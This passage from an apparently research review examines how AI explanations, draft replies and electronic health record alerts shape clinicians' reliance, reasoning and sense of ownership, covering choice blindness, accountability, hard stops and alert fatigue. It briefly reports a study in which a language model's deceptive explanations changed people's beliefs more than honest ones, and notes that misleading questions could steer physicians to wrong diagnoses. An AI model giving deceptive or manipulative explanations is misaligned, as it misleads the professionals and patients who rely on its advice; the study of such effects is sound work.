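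Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, but accuracy is a poor measure of overreliance on a task this hard. Only 11.5% of the physicians' initial, unaided diagnoses were correct, and replacing one wrong diagnosis with another does not lower accuracy. The physicians could therefore have followed the AI's wrong advice often without their scores falling much.

The comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task, avoids the difference in difficulty. More of the students were what Xu and colleagues call deferential, meaning that they gave correct answers only when the AI was right. But this definition depends on skill as well as deference. Suppose a physician ignores the AI completely and has an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each image correctly. The chance of being wrong on both of two images with wrong AI advice is

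0.885 × 0.885 ≈ 0.78

This physician would appear to defer to the AI 78% of the time. Part of the difference between students and physicians may therefore reflect their knowledge of skin disease rather than how readily they followed the AI.

Tasks that professionals can do well without help provide better evidence on expertise. The radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' 2021 experiment rejected wrong advice more often than the other physicians, but more than a quarter of them never rejected it. The dermatology physicians who used CORA answered seven in ten questions correctly on their own, but gave up most of their correct answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Expertise makes it easier to check advice, but professionals may not look for flaws in it if they think the evidence has already been checked.

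Seeing an explanation early may weaken the advantage further. Half of Xu and colleagues' participants saw the AI's output from the start, and the other half gave their own diagnosis first. Among physicians who received written reasoning, the share classed as deferential was 19.0 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's output first. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in physicians' resistance to wrong advice. However, the 153 physicians were divided among eight versions of the experiment, with about 19 in each, so a 19-point difference is only about four people. The order had no detectable effect on the final accuracy of physicians or lay people.

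Spitzer and colleagues cite conflicting research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a first hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. Early advice probably helps when it is right and the physician has no good answer yet. A written explanation adds a risk, because a physician who hasn't yet made a diagnosis has nothing to compare the argument with.

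### Confidence after reading an explanation

Explanations can also change how sure professionals are. In Xu and colleagues' study, physicians became significantly more confident only when the advice came with image highlights or written reasoning, and the increases were small. Their confidence also matched their accuracy more closely with written reasoning (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). When the AI was wrong, written reasoning still improved this match for physicians but worsened it for lay people.

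The physicians may have used the reasoning to judge how strong the case for a diagnosis was, even when they did not change their answer. By contrast, Gaube and colleagues' annotations had little effect on the confidence of radiologists or other physicians.

Such ratings do not measure ownership. A physician who finds an argument persuasive but checks none of it may feel that the resulting decision reflects their own reasoning, just as a physician who compares each step with the patient's record may. The physician who checked nothing could then give the argument's reasons as their own.

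## Explanations adopted as the professional's own reasons

Suppose a program advises a GP to refer a man urgently for suspected bowel cancer, and gives as reasons that his iron level has fallen and his bowel habits have changed. The GP finds these reasons convincing and puts them in the referral letter. When a colleague asks a month later why the GP referred the man, the GP cites the iron level and the bowel habits and doesn't mention the program.

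If professionals often adopt an explanation's reasons as their own, explanations could increase their sense of ownership while they do less of the thinking. Someone who can give good reasons for a decision will probably agree that it reflects their own reasoning, wherever the reasons came from. This hypothesis has four steps, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

| Step | In the example | Evidence |
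|---|---|---|
| The advice arrives with a reason | The program cites the iron and the bowel habits | True of any display with an explanation |
| The professional finds the reason plausible | The GP is convinced | Experiments with lay people and physicians |
| The reason enters the professional's own text | The GP puts it in the letter | Physicians keep parts of AI drafts, but studies mostly count words |
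| Asked later, the professional gives the reason as their own | The GP repeats it to a colleague | Only indirect evidence, from experiments without AI |

An explanation can be plausible without being sound. As described earlier, physicians often gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* that an AI's deceptive explanations changed lay people's beliefs more often than its honest ones.

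### Checking a reason before adopting it

Professionals have long borrowed reasons from each other. A GP might phone a specialist, hear that falling iron in a man needs an explanation, check the blood results and use that reason in the letter. Having learned the reason, the GP could apply it to the next patient without phoning anyone. Another GP might copy a program's explanation without opening the blood results, and the two letters could be identical.

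Researchers could tell the two apart by looking for claims that a check would have shown to be unsupported. In the trial with planted errors, the AI's argument for ALS cited a test that the physicians had never received. A physician who repeated that claim in an answer must not have checked it against the patient's record.

Researchers could also test what people have learned by taking the AI away. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) did this with 628 lay people in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Some people saw ordinary explanations, which only justified the AI's choice, while others saw explanations of why that choice differed from the one a person would probably make. The contrastive explanations did more to improve people's ability to decide without AI, and decisions were no less accurate. An explanation that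 only justifies the AI's answer may therefore give professionals a reason they can record without teaching them much.

Checking doesn't catch everything, though. According to *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are especially hard to find, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. If the man with low iron had recently donated blood and the program left this out, the GP could confirm both facts in the explanation and still adopt a poor reason.

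### Reasons for choices people did not make

A professional who repeats the program's reason a month later need not be lying. People can be sincerely mistaken about why they chose something.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Three times in each series of 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

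People noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 trials (13%), and in no more than 26% when later reports were included. In the other trials, people explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the face in front of them had, which could not have been reasons for the original choice. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch found those explanations just as confident and detailed as the rest.

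Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness, and it also occurs with food. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) switched samples of jam and tea after people had chosen between them. People detected no more than a third of the switches, and they missed at least half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

These experiments are a reason to treat a professional's sincere account of a decision as weak evidence of how they reached it, but they do not show that professionals adopt an AI's reasons. Participants invented reasons for an outcome the experimenters had switched, whereas a professional using an AI is given reasons and still chooses the outcome. Choosing between two faces also has no consequences and leaves no record. People noticed more switches when they had unlimited time to choose, so a GP who has thought hard about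 a referral may remember the reasons better.

### Justifying a decision before and after making it

Professionals know that they may have to justify their decisions. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when this expectation reduces bias, worsens it or has no effect. The outcome depends largely on whether people have already committed themselves.

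In an earlier experiment, reported in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 lay participants about four disputed policies, including the death penalty. Some answered anonymously, while the others expected to justify their positions to another participant, whose political views they either knew or did not know. Some wrote down their thoughts before taking a position and some afterwards, but all the accountable participants knew from the start that they would have to justify themselves. Coders scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7, giving low scores for mentioning a single consideration and higher scores for weighing opposing ones.

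| Expected listener | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they did not know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who expected to face a listener whose views they did not know thought in more complex ways if they had not yet taken a position, and in simpler ways if they had. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that those who had not taken a position were anticipating objections, while those who had were collecting arguments that they were right. People who knew the listener's views and had not yet taken a position shifted towards those views.

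In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He said accountability helps only when people answer to an audience they respect, don't know that audience's views, and are under no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

GPs usually write a referral letter after deciding to refer. If they behave like the people in the experiment, they will by then be looking for arguments to support their decision, and the program provides one. They may also have a good idea of what the reader will accept. A supervisor who can see the program's advice is unlikely to question a letter that gives the same reason. But the participants in the experiment had no adviser, so applying the findings to GPs who use the program is an extrapolation.

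### How much of an AI draft physicians keep

When a professional uses an AI's reason in a letter or note, researchers can compare the two texts. Most of the evidence comes from medicine. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 physicians at a Dutch hospital whose software used GPT-4 to draft replies to patients. The physicians could start each reply from the draft or from a blank page.

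The physicians started from the draft in 529 of 919 replies (58%), but only 227 final texts, about a quarter of all replies, matched the draft by 10% or more. Among these, the median word overlap was 86% on one measure and 51% on another, so it is unclear how much of the draft the physicians kept.

One exchange in the study illustrates why word overlap is weak evidence of a professional's reasons. The AI's draft advised a patient to wait three weeks after a norovirus infection before sending in a stool sample, because the virus can stay in the stool that long. The physician also mentioned three weeks, but advised waiting four and explained what could follow if the result was high. The physician could have taken the three-week figure from the draft, but may have already known it or seen it in the patient's message. The draft begins by confirming the figure, which suggests that the patient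 had brought it up.

Other studies of patient messages suggest that physicians use drafts selectively. In one example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a physician kept the first paragraph unchanged and added details about the patient to the second. In another, the physician replaced a 103-word draft with a 59-word reply. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes the physicians in that study as keeping the pleasantries and editing the substance. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them.

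Physicians edit clinic notes much less. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a program listened to consultations and drafted the notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in the 960 notes with editing data, and left 143 notes (14.9%) exactly as the AI had written them. Individual physicians' average changes ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of the words. Light editing does not necessarily mean that physicians adopted the AI's reasons, because the program may have written down reasons the physician had given aloud.

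*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) compares clinicians' replies with AI drafts by content and theme. This comes closer to tracking reasons than counting shared words does, but to identify where a reason came from, researchers also need to know what the physician thought before reading the draft.

### Responsibility in interviews with trainee GPs

Physicians may insist that they are responsible for a decision and still be unsure how much of the reasoning is their own. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 trainee GPs in Germany, 15 of whom used AI at least several times a week. Eleven said that responsibility stays with the physician, and the trainees did not accept "The LLM said so" as a justification. Seven worried that AI support could make doctors feel less responsible or lead them to treat decisions as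 coming from outside.

Five of the trainees expressed both views. The two are compatible, because a person can remain answerable for a decision while feeling less responsible for it. Trainees described the AI as an outside perspective that could make a decision feel easier, and several thought this relief could be misleading because their responsibility had not changed. So if professionals do adopt an AI's reasons, they might feel more strongly that a decision reflects their own reasoning but less strongly that they are answerable for it.

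Many trainees said they formed their own view before consulting the AI. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Yet seven saw a danger that doctors would adopt plausible answers uncritically, and three of the seven admitted that the AI had strongly influenced them or nearly had.

AI can also repeat a professional's own reason, which then looks like independent support. Nine trainees used AI to check a view they had already formed. One warned that it can create a false sense of security when it comes up with the same idea, and another that a leading question tends to produce the answer the doctor already has in mind. Similarly, the AI in the Everett trial often repeated physicians' diagnoses.

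Interviews cannot show how often trainees adopt an AI's reasons. Trainees who did so without noticing could not report it, and those who noticed might not want to admit it to a fellow physician.

### Advisers who appeal to a person's values

People may adopt a reason more readily if it appeals to something they already care about. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 lay people a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a presentation at work. Someone who valued caring for others above achievement would see these replies:

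| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices across all dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the decision and the reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows care for the friend | 31% |
| Shares only the decision | Go to the party | It shows competence and improves one's reputation | 29% |
| Shares only the reasons | Stay home | Looking after a friendship includes not overextending oneself | 40% |

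For advice on a similar decision, participants most often chose the adviser that argued from their values for the opposite option. The two advisers that recommended the favoured option were about equally popular, so matching reasons alone were not enough to make an adviser more popular. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative, as long as it appeals to values they accept.

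An adviser like this might change a professional's decision while leaving them feeling that the decision expressed their own values. For example, a recruiter who cares about team spirit might accept an unexpected candidate because the program's explanation appeals to team spirit. The experiment did not test this, because it did not measure ownership or whether anyone adopted an adviser's decision or reasons. The choices were also hypothetical, and the researchers inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire.

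The preference also disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks without seeing what the advisers would recommend. Participants became more reluctant to use any adviser as its role grew, declining all three in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about drafting a message and 38% of choices about letting an adviser act for them.

### Displays that ask for the professional's reasoning

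Phrasing a reason as a question is one way to discourage people from copying it. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, asked 204 lay people to judge whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. Some received an AI's explanation, some the relevant information as a question, and others no feedback. Those who received questions recognised flawed statements better than either of the other groups.

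For the woman with drooping eyelids described earlier, a program might display a question about which disease would explain weakness that gets worse during the day. The physician would have to supply the connection to myasthenia gravis. But a misleading question, such as which fatal nerve disease causes trouble swallowing, would steer the physician towards ALS without naming it. The physician might then feel full ownership of a wrong diagnosis because they had produced both the answer and the reason. The AI in the experiment was always right, so the results don't show how people respond to misleading questions.

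A display can also show evidence without a conclusion. *Show me the evidence* (2026) groups this approach with requiring people to judge first, because both encourage people to consider the evidence themselves. In the news-sorting experiment described earlier, showing evidence instead of a recommendation reduced overreliance on an AI that was often wrong, but lowered accuracy when the AI was usually right. A professional who receives only evidence still has to work out what it supports, though they may not notice what the program left out.

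Professionals could also write down their own reasons before seeing the program's. The judgment-first physicians in the Everett trial did this and still used the AI's analysis. Tetlock and colleagues found that accountable people thought in simpler ways once they had taken a position, which suggests asking for considerations on both sides before asking for an answer. Most judgment-first displays ask for the answer straight away. Asking for reasons afterwards, as some alerts do when a professional overrides them, encourages professionals to defend the decision.

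Another option is to tell people what the AI might favour. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on an AI when the researchers described it as having values. Such a description could make professionals more alert to the priorities behind an argument, but people who rely less on the AI do not necessarily reason better.

### Testing whether ownership rises as reasoning falls

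In the writing experiment described earlier, suggestions in the writer's own style raised ownership even though people used more of the AI's text. This is the closest evidence that ownership can rise while a person contributes less. In the negotiation experiment, however, a completed AI analysis lowered ownership, so participants had not fully adopted its reasoning as their own by the end of the session. They might have done so later, after forgetting which points were the AI's, but the experiment did not follow them up.

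A direct test would vary the reason and keep the advice the same. Researchers could show GPs the same patient with the same recommendation to refer, and randomly assign each GP to see the falling iron as the reason, the change in bowel habits, or no reason. A week later, the researchers could ask the GPs why they had made their decision. If those who saw the iron explanation mostly cited iron and the others did not, the reason would have come from the program. The researchers could then ask the GPs where they got their reason, and check the software's records to see who had opened the blood results before deciding. Measuring ownership at the time of the decision and again a week later would show whether it grew as the GPs forgot the source.

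## Pop-up alerts, hard stops and passive displays

A busy physician may never open the panel that explains an algorithm's advice. Designers can make the advice harder to miss by interrupting the work, and harder to ignore by asking for a reason or blocking the order. Most of the evidence comes from electronic health records, the software clinicians use to read patients' histories and order tests and drugs.

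Suppose a physician is about to prescribe an antibiotic to a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Some antibiotics make serious bleeding more likely in these patients. The prescribing software could warn the physician in five ways.

| Form | What the physician sees | What it takes to prescribe anyway | What the software typically records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon | A warning symbol beside the patient's name | Nothing | The prescription |
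| Inline note | "Takes warfarin: bleeding risk" next to the antibiotic in the order form | Nothing | The prescription |
| Pop-up that can be dismissed | The same words in a window that covers the form | Closing the window | The prescription and the dismissal |
| Pop-up that demands a reason | A window with a list of reasons or an empty text box | Choosing or typing a reason | The reason, sometimes where colleagues can read it |
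| Hard stop | A message that the order cannot go through | Meeting a set condition, such as phoning a pharmacist | The blocked order and how the physician met the condition |

Icons and inline notes are passive displays, and the other three forms are interruptive alerts. With a passive display, the record looks the same whether the physician considered and rejected the warning or never saw it.

The table separates messages that block a prescription from those that let the physician pick a reason from a list and carry on. Some researchers call any message that needs an answer a hard stop, but these two kinds leave the physician in very different positions.

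### A pop-up and an icon for the same suicide risk

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared a pop-up with an icon in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Not all the clinics routinely asked patients about suicide, although some of the diseases they treat, such as Huntington's, raise the risk.

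When a patient checked in, a statistical model used diagnoses, medicines, past visits and demographic details to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or more, the software randomly assigned the visit to one of the two displays. Over six months, it did this for 596 of 7,732 visits, involving 561 patients and 71 clinicians.

In the pop-up group, a window opened where the clinician could choose to assess the patient's suicide risk or dismiss the alert. An icon also appeared in the panel that summarises the patient's details. In the other group, only the icon appeared, labelled "elevated suicide risk score", and the clinician had to hover over it to open the same window, with the same advice and choices.

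| | Pop-up and icon | Icon only |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician decided to assess the risk and documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The share of visits with a decision to assess was about 11 times as high with the pop-up, and the odds of that decision were 17.7 times as high (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 48.8). Walsh and colleagues describe the odds ratio as an 18-fold higher rate, which overstates the difference in rates.

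Since the advice was identical and the assignment random, the interruption must have caused the difference. The icon may have had no effect. A year earlier, with neither display in use, clinicians in the same clinics had documented an assessment at 8% of visits by patients with similar predicted risk, a higher rate than in the icon group.

The trial provides much less evidence about clinicians' judgment. At 295 visits in the icon group, clinicians recorded no decision to assess the patient. Some may have noticed the icon and disagreed, some may have meant to return to it, and many probably never saw it. Clinicians who dismissed the pop-up had at least responded to it, but they could close it in a second without thinking about the patient.

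Choosing to assess the patient is also weak evidence of agreement with the model. In the pop-up group, clinicians documented no assessment after 58 of their 121 decisions to assess. They may have talked to those patients without writing it down, or clicked the option just to close the window. In the icon group, where nobody had to respond, clinicians documented an assessment after 11 of 12 such decisions.

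The trial also does not show which patients needed an assessment. It was too small to detect an effect on suicide attempts, and the records showed no attempts or suicidal thoughts in either group during the following 30 days. The model's average estimate was a little over 3%, which would mean about 19 attempts among 561 patients. Chance cannot explain a gap that large, so either the model overestimated the risk in these clinics or the records missed some events. If the model overestimated the risk, clinicians had better reason to close the window than the warning implied.

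Passive displays can work in other settings. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* reviews six hospital studies that made information more visible. In one, a hospital reworded the urine tests on an ordering list so that clinicians had to choose between an option for patients with urinary symptoms and one for patients without. They ordered about three fewer urine cultures per 100 orders. In another, showing clinicians the cost of scans when they ordered them made no difference. Clinicians had to read the reworded list to order a urine test, but they could easily order a scan without considering its price.

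### A hard stop that delayed treatment

Everyone who triggers a hard stop has to respond to it, including physicians who were right to place the order. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a hard stop against prescribing warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination known to cause bleeding. The participants were 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals, nearly all of them resident physicians.

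For half the clinicians, the system blocked an order for one drug if the patient was already on the other. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* explains that they could get round the block by stating that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, or by phoning the pharmacist. Penn Medicine, which ran the trial, calls this a "nearly hard stop" because the ways round it were deliberately inconvenient. For the other half, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the combination, as was usual at the hospitals.

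Strom and colleagues counted a response as desired if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the other group. The hospitals' ethics board ended the planned seven-month trial after six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, though Penn Medicine reports that none of the four was harmed.

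The ethics board had initially hesitated because it thought the hard stop was so obviously useful that withholding it from half the clinicians might be unethical.

If clinicians in the hard-stop group had responded like the others, they would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders instead of 111. The hard stop therefore prevented roughly 85 quick reorders and caused four known delays. Whether the benefit outweighed the harm depends on how many patients would have bled, which the reorder count doesn't measure. A physician who gave up on a drug the patient needed would also have counted as a success. The count may also understate the pharmacists' effect, because a phone call after the first ten minutes could still have changed the prescription.

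The delays illustrate a general problem with blocking. The designers had anticipated one good reason for prescribing both drugs, and physicians who had a different reason had to find a pharmacist. With a dismissible pop-up, physicians can act immediately on what they know about the patient.

Later reviews mostly favour alerts but repeat the warning about harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies, mostly of interruptive alerts, and almost all the studies reported better prescribing. It mentions the Philadelphia delays and a hospital where surgical infections rose after an alert encouraged shorter courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery, an increase that studies measuring only prescriptions would have missed.

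TechTarget quotes a review by Powers and colleagues, who see an important role for hard stops but want designers to test them with users and look for possible harms. One study in that review reported that clinicians accepted its hard stops well, probably because the stops appeared rarely.

### Making clinicians sign a reason

A pop-up can ask for a reason and still let the order through. Meeker and colleagues tested this in a trial, published in *JAMA* in 2016, that aimed to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections that do not call for them. According to the pilot study, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, a clinician who started to prescribe an antibiotic saw a short summary of the guideline, an empty box for a justification, and a notice that other clinicians could read the answer in the patient's record. If the clinician left the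 box empty, the record would state "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If the clinician cancelled the prescription, nothing appeared in the record.

One reason to expect an effect, according to the trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, is that asking for a justification signals that clinicians are not supposed to prescribe, which may persuade them that the guideline is medically right. Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024) say in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* that the method reduced overprescribing, and they went on to use it to try to reduce unnecessary tests.

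Persell and colleagues randomly assigned 60 primary care clinics in the Chicago area, with 371 clinicians, to either a short online course or the course plus 18 months of alerts. The alerts warned about harms and described what other doctors or guidelines considered normal. One concerned prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood test for prostate cancer, in men aged 76 or over. It began "You are ordering a test that no guideline recommends", according to HealthDay's *Doctor 'Alert' Warnings Helped One Health System Reduce Unnecessary Tests* (2024). The alerts about PSA and urine tests, but not the one about overtreating diabetes, also prompted clinicians to enter a reason, which then appeared in the patient's chart under the heading "Testing Justification".

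| Annual rate per 100 eligible patients | Alerts and course | Course only | Adjusted difference in change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSA tests (reason requested) | 32.0 before, 28.5 after | 28.2 before, 32.4 after | −8.7 (−10.2 to −7.1) |
| Urine tests without a recorded indication (reason requested) | 33.7 before, 24.2 after | 27.3 before, 24.9 after | −5.5 (−7.0 to −3.6) |
| Diabetes overtreatment (no reason requested) | 20.0 before, 16.7 after | 15.9 before, 15.9 after | −1.4 (−2.9 to −0.03) |

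The alerts that prompted clinicians for a reason had the larger effects. But skipping a test is easier than taking a patient off a drug, so the prompt may not explain the difference. The trial also didn't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the warnings about harm. More than half of the PSA effect came from a rise in testing at the clinics without alerts. The fall in urine tests might partly reflect a change in record-keeping. A test counted as unnecessary only if the record contained no diagnosis to justify it, and an alert about missing reasons could lead clinicians to enter one.

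Persell and colleagues found no increase in emergency care for urinary infections or high blood sugar. But among patients whose diabetes had been overtreated, very high blood sugar became more common, by about one extra patient in 200.

Requiring a reason for an order influences physicians through concern for their reputation, whereas a hard stop removes the option. A physician who believes that an 80-year-old man needs a PSA test can still order it immediately by entering a reason that colleagues may read. The decision remains the physician's and is more clearly recorded as such. If anything, this should make the physician feel more responsible, though neither trial measured that. A hard stop gives part of the decision to whoever wrote the rule or to the pharmacist who takes the physician's call.

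The arrangement puts uneven pressure on the two choices, because clinicians must explain prescribing an antibiotic but not cancelling the prescription, even if the patient needed the drug. Some may cancel to avoid typing or to keep an embarrassing explanation out of the record. Clinicians also see the request after they have chosen the test or drug, when research on justification suggests that people tend to look for arguments that support their choice.

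HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that after Persell and colleagues switched off the alerts, the effect on urine testing lasted but the effect on PSA testing did not. Clinicians who had come to see PSA tests in old men as pointless would presumably have kept avoiding them. For many, the alert seems to have curbed a habit of ordering the test without changing their view of it.

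### Alert fatigue

*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes alert fatigue as the result of too many alerts, which desensitise clinicians and make them respond less to important and trivial warnings alike.

Alert fatigue can begin as a sensible response to poor alerts. Suppose a hospital's drug alerts have a precision of 5%, which means that five in every 100 point to a real danger. The other 95 might concern drug combinations that patients have taken safely for years, or recorded allergies that were really upset stomachs. A physician who closes alerts unread will be right 95% of the time, which reinforces the habit. The five true alerts look like the others, so the physician closes them too.

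Reading 100 alerts carefully, at 30 seconds each, takes 50 minutes, or ten minutes for every real danger found. A physician with 15 minutes per patient may reasonably decide to spend that time on the patient instead.

The same example shows how little an override rate reveals about judgment.

| Physician | False alerts overridden, out of 95 | True alerts overridden, out of 5 | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
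| Judges every alert correctly | 95 | 0 | 95% |
| Closes every alert unread | 95 | 5 | 100% |
| Obeys every alert | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The override rates of the best physician and the most careless one differ by five percentage points. A physician who followed five random alerts and dismissed the rest would have the same override rate as the best one, but would miss all five real dangers 77% of the time. The physician with the lowest override rate would change treatment needlessly for 95 patients.

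Whether an alert counts as false also depends on the action it recommends because, as with risk cut-offs, a mild step can be worth taking even when the risk is low. If the Vanderbilt model's estimates were right, about 97 in 100 pop-ups concerned someone who would not attempt suicide in the next month, but the pop-up recommended only an assessment.

### What recent override rates measure

Override rates in recent studies range from about a third of alerts to nearly all of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) puts the upper end for medication alerts above 90% and warns that overriding can become automatic, so that clinicians miss the alerts that could prevent harm.

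At the lower end, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%) in the 2025 study *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*. The alerts concerned patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. The override rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, whereas it should have climbed if alert fatigue had been building up.

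Override rates in that study varied with the patient's drug history and metabolism, which suggests that clinicians were reading the alerts. They overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had taken a drug of this type before, while the published counts imply a rate of 4% for all other patients. Many clinicians probably reasoned that a patient with that history had already tolerated such a drug, which is relevant evidence but does not rule out later harm. Clinicians also overrode fewer alerts for patients with the slowest metabolism (30%) than for those in the intermediate group (39%).

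Clinicians are right to dismiss some alerts because they reach the wrong person or come at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompts physicians to check a new patient's home medicines before the pharmacists have done their part. Another, meant for hospital staff, also appears when an outpatient clinician opens the record. Local settings matter too. In *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (2026), hospitals that used their pumps' safety software about equally often had very different alert and override rates.

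A high override rate doesn't prove that the advice had no influence. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,243 alerts about patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. The alert opened with the patient's chart and offered preselected orders for a drug and a blood test. Primary care physicians had to accept the alert, postpone it or give a reason for overriding it. They overrode 59.6% and postponed another 14.6%. When they placed an order through the alert, they usually left it unsigned.

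The alert seems to have influenced physicians more than those figures indicate. Physicians in the trial who received it signed recommended orders for 49.9% of their patients, compared with 34.6% for physicians who did not, presumably because many wrote the order themselves later in the visit. *Clinical Decision Support for Hypertension Management in Chronic Kidney Disease*, the trial's main report, found that blood pressure also fell more among patients whose physicians received the alert. Physicians most often overrode the alert because they planned to measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. Overriding it therefore often meant postponing the decision, and the advice may have shaped what the physician did next.

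The ticked orders also appear to have led physicians to sign a drug order by accident in four cases. One patient noticed that the visit summary listed a blood pressure drug they had never taken, and the physician cancelled the order.

The alerts studied in *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues, 2026) had almost no effect. They appeared 66,634 times at New York University's hospitals and clinics, suggesting less intensive diabetes treatment for patients aged 75 or over. Clinicians acted through the alert at only 54 of nearly 40,000 visits, and the accompanying trial found no change in prescribing. The odds that a clinician would act on an alert roughly halved with each further alert at the same visit. This is consistent with fatigue, but visits with many alerts may also involve sicker patients.

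The software undercounted how often clinicians acted on alerts. In 208 comments added to alerts, clinicians indicated that they had used the advice, for example by lowering a dose. Yet the software had recorded an action for only a handful of the alerts with comments. These clinicians seem to have changed the treatment in the ordinary order form, and the software did not link those changes to the alert.

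### Clinicians' comments on autonomy and responsibility

The comments that clinicians type into alerts are the closest evidence on ownership in these studies, and many are about whose decision it is. In 125 comments in the New York study, clinicians wrote that another clinician was looking after the patient's diabetes. One example was "DM followed by PCP", meaning that the primary care physician was handling it. Physicians in the kidney study wrote "Not PCP" and "managed by specialists".

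These clinicians declined to make a decision they did not consider theirs. Requiring a response from whoever opens the chart does not make that person the patient's regular doctor. It may even blur responsibility, because the record will show that a clinician saw the warning and did nothing, while the colleague who should have handled it may never have received it.

In other comments, clinicians defended their own judgment. The New York clinicians disagreed with the alert or its guideline in 308 comments, often because the patient was doing well on the current treatment. One wrote, "look at his glucose; these prompts are silly". In the kidney study, physicians pointed out that a repeat reading was normal, or that the recommended drug had once caused a dangerous reaction. Writing such a comment takes some thought about the patient, but another physician entered "x" as the required reason.

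The angriest comment in the kidney study was about the interruption: "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT". (BPA is the software's name for such alerts.) This physician could reject the treatment but couldn't start the visit without being interrupted. The complaint is about agency, and the physician may still have felt full ownership of the prescription. Another objected that the alert came too early, before they had met the patient. When advice opens along with the chart, everyone sees the advice first, whether or not they would have chosen that order.

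Hard stops restrict the decision itself, sometimes on purpose. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* reports interviews about a state law that caps some opioid prescriptions. One administrator said the hospital had put alerts into its records "so they cannot prescribe for more than that". The physician still has to face a patient in pain, but the legislature has set the upper limit. Physicians might resent this or be relieved to have a rule to point to, and either reaction would lower their sense that the dose was their own choice.

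That last step is conjecture, because no clinician in these studies was asked how far a decision felt like their own. The comments are also a poor sample. New York clinicians commented on about 1% of alerts, and those who did may have been unusually annoyed or conscientious. Vanderbilt clinicians left 40 comments, mostly to record whether they had screened the patient and what the result was. Only four of the comments were objections that the alert did not suit the patient.

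## Showing advice only in some cases

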